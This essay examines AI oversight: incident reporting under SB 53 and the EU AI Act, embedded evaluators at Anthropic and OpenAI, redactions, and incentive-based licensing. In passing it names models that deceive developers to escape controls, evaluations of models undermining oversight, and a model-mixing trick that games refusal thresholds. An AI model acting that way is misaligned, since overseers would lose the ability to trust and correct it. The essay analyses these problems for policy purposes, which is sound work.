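Developers of the most capable models have reporting duties under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and under the European Union's AI Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

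| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Regular reports | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
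| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for the larger developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is low. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a new model and cost the developer $10 million, and being caught hiding it would bring the same loss plus the penalty. With a $1 million penalty, reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. With a $15 million penalty, a 40% chance would be enough. A prosecutor might count several violations in one incident, which would narrow the gap between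 the two cases. The European Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began.

The developer also has to decide whether an event is reportable. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or stolen model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so a developer could dispute whether a similar event was reportable. In a similar dispute over whether a kiln is banked, an inspector can consult oxygen and temperature readings, but there are no such readings for an AI incident.

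The public does not see most of what the authorities receive. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years, so a prosecutor could compare it with the public version.

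Discovery therefore depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Engineers on other teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover dangers that involve no lawbreaking. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential tool for reporting them.

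### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access.

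Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Problems in pollution auditing suggest four questions about both programs.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
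|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee, but gets free use of Anthropic's models for the work | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment |
| Who rechecks the results? | METR rechecks Anthropic's own risk report; there seems to be no second body that rechecks METR | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets Transluce's full findings, but does not repeat the tests |
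| Who controls publication? | METR writes the report and Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports and OpenAI can request redactions |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their developer's controls and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

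Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that this is more like contract work than independent assessment. That seems right, though the research may still make the models safer.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

A company that chooses its evaluators can also turn one away. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. An audit firm in Gujarat could likewise lose a client for being honest with it, but nothing in Anthropic's case shows that the company was avoiding a bad result.

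METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of pressure. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it doesn't depend on the companies' fees. But it could not do this work without the access those companies give it.

Personal ties can also matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last criticism is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement even if a donor funded more staff and METR adopted a stricter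 conflict-of-interest policy.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose role it announced in September 2026, a month before METR's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans for each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard with this much business tied to Anthropic, unless its evaluation team is very well insulated from the rest of the firm.

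Anthropic admits that evaluation should not be funded this way and, as Stanciuc reports, would prefer pooled or government money, but neither exists yet. With a common fund, and a third party assigning the evaluators as in Gujarat, companies would no longer choose or pay their own evaluators. But random assignment would be less useful while only a handful of organisations can do the work and METR already assesses both companies.

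One proposal could make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but if the ban applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single company and have nothing to compare that company's claims against.

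### A recheck of Anthropic's figures

METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic shows what a company's own account can leave out. The public version, from August 2026, put the speed-up from AI in Anthropic's research at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

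Anthropic's estimate was just under two, so the public statement was not false, unlike the invented readings in Gujarat. But the public version left out the uncertainty, which was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

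METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

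The result still depends on numbers that Anthropic produced. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, they would account for some of the apparent acceleration. A second team with the same access could test this, but outsiders cannot because much of the evidence is secret.

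### What the public gets to read

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models a year earlier, it judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

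Anthropic said that the 2026 redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has also argued that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. These are serious reasons. If a company has found a way to double the pace of its research, publishing the method could also speed up its rivals, which a safety evaluator might be worried about.

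But the same information is often relevant to the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that other experts might interpret differently.

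Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque expert judgment. Cotra considers the science of how people might lose control of AI too young for an evaluator to verify a company's claims the way an accountant verifies accounts. Inspectors can measure whether a factory's dust exceeded 150 milligrams, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developer. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers dispute the method as well as the result.

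METR may disclose that Anthropic used its right to redact and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures make it harder for Anthropic to hide a damaging fact unnoticed, although readers can't tell a damaging redaction from a harmless one. Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator the same freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledges approving new evaluators' reports.

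OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some ways. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. Suppose the internal model deceives its users in 10% of tests and the released one in 1%. Transluce could publish the 1% figure but would have to send the 10% figure to the board committee. Every published number would be true, but the public would not see the worse result. Transluce deserves credit for announcing this restriction in advance, so that readers don't assume a good result for the released models also covers the internal ones.

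Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, give it a useful protection against selective redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

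This helps only if the engineer talks to Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew what the report had left out, so an investigator free to talk to any of them would have had a good chance of finding out.

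OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. But OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests. EconoTimes reported in December, in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be better than a misleading pass, provided OpenAI doesn't present the inconclusive report as a pass. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

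### Rules that make unsafe models unprofitable

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can get developers of non-compliant models to stay out of the market by choice. The paper assumes that a developer knows more about its system than the regulator does, and that the regulator can only observe how the system behaves on a limited number of cases.

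The developer pays an entry fee, C, and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets the most that the developer may earn, depending on the test results, up to a cap, R. The menu has to meet two conditions:

- a developer that breaks the requirement can't expect to earn more than C under any licence;
- a developer that meets the requirement can expect to earn more than C under at least one.

One such licence works like a series of bets. Suppose a model must handle more than 90% of cases safely, and the licence has a fee and a starting value of $1 million. In this version, each safe result multiplies the licence's value by 1.1 and each unsafe one by 0.1. If the model is safe in exactly 90% of cases, the licence breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After 20 independent cases, with a cap high enough not to matter, the results are as follows.

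| True share of safe results | Average value of the licence | Chance of earning back the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.12 million | 1% |
| 90% | $1 million | 12% |
| 98% | $4.66 million | 67% |

The burden of proof falls on the developer because it pays before anyone tests the model. But the guarantee holds only on average. In this example, one unsafe result out of 20 eliminates the profit, so even the developer of the 98% model has a one-in-three chance of losing money. A small company might decline to take part even if its model complies. It could reduce the risk by choosing smaller stakes and more test cases.

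Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists only if the set of non-compliant systems is convex, meaning that any random mixture of them is also non-compliant. The set must also include its boundary. Many sensible rules fail the convexity requirement. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests about chemistry and more than 80% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 100% and 70%, while model B refuses 70% and 100%, so both break the rule. But a developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 85% of both kinds, and complies.

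Whether this is cheating depends on the purpose of the rule. The average user does face an 85% refusal rate, but someone who wants help with hacking can keep asking until the request reaches model A, which is no safer than before. If the regulator closes the loophole by rejecting all such mixtures, it also has to reject an honest company's single model that refuses 85% of both kinds of request, since the test results look the same. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average, which removes the loophole but allows a very good score on chemistry to make up for a poor one on hacking.

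They also tested the method on image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while a model trained without this precaution never earned back its fee. In a simulated test of fairness between two groups, some developers just inside the limit also stayed out, because the regulator's statistic overstated their unfairness.

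Applying this to the most capable models would be much harder. A catastrophic failure may be so rare that no practical test would reveal it. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a regulator would need about three million cases without a failure. It would also need results that the developer can't edit and cases that the model can't recognise as a test. The licence works by limiting what a developer can earn from customers, so it gives no protection against a model the developer keeps for its own researchers.
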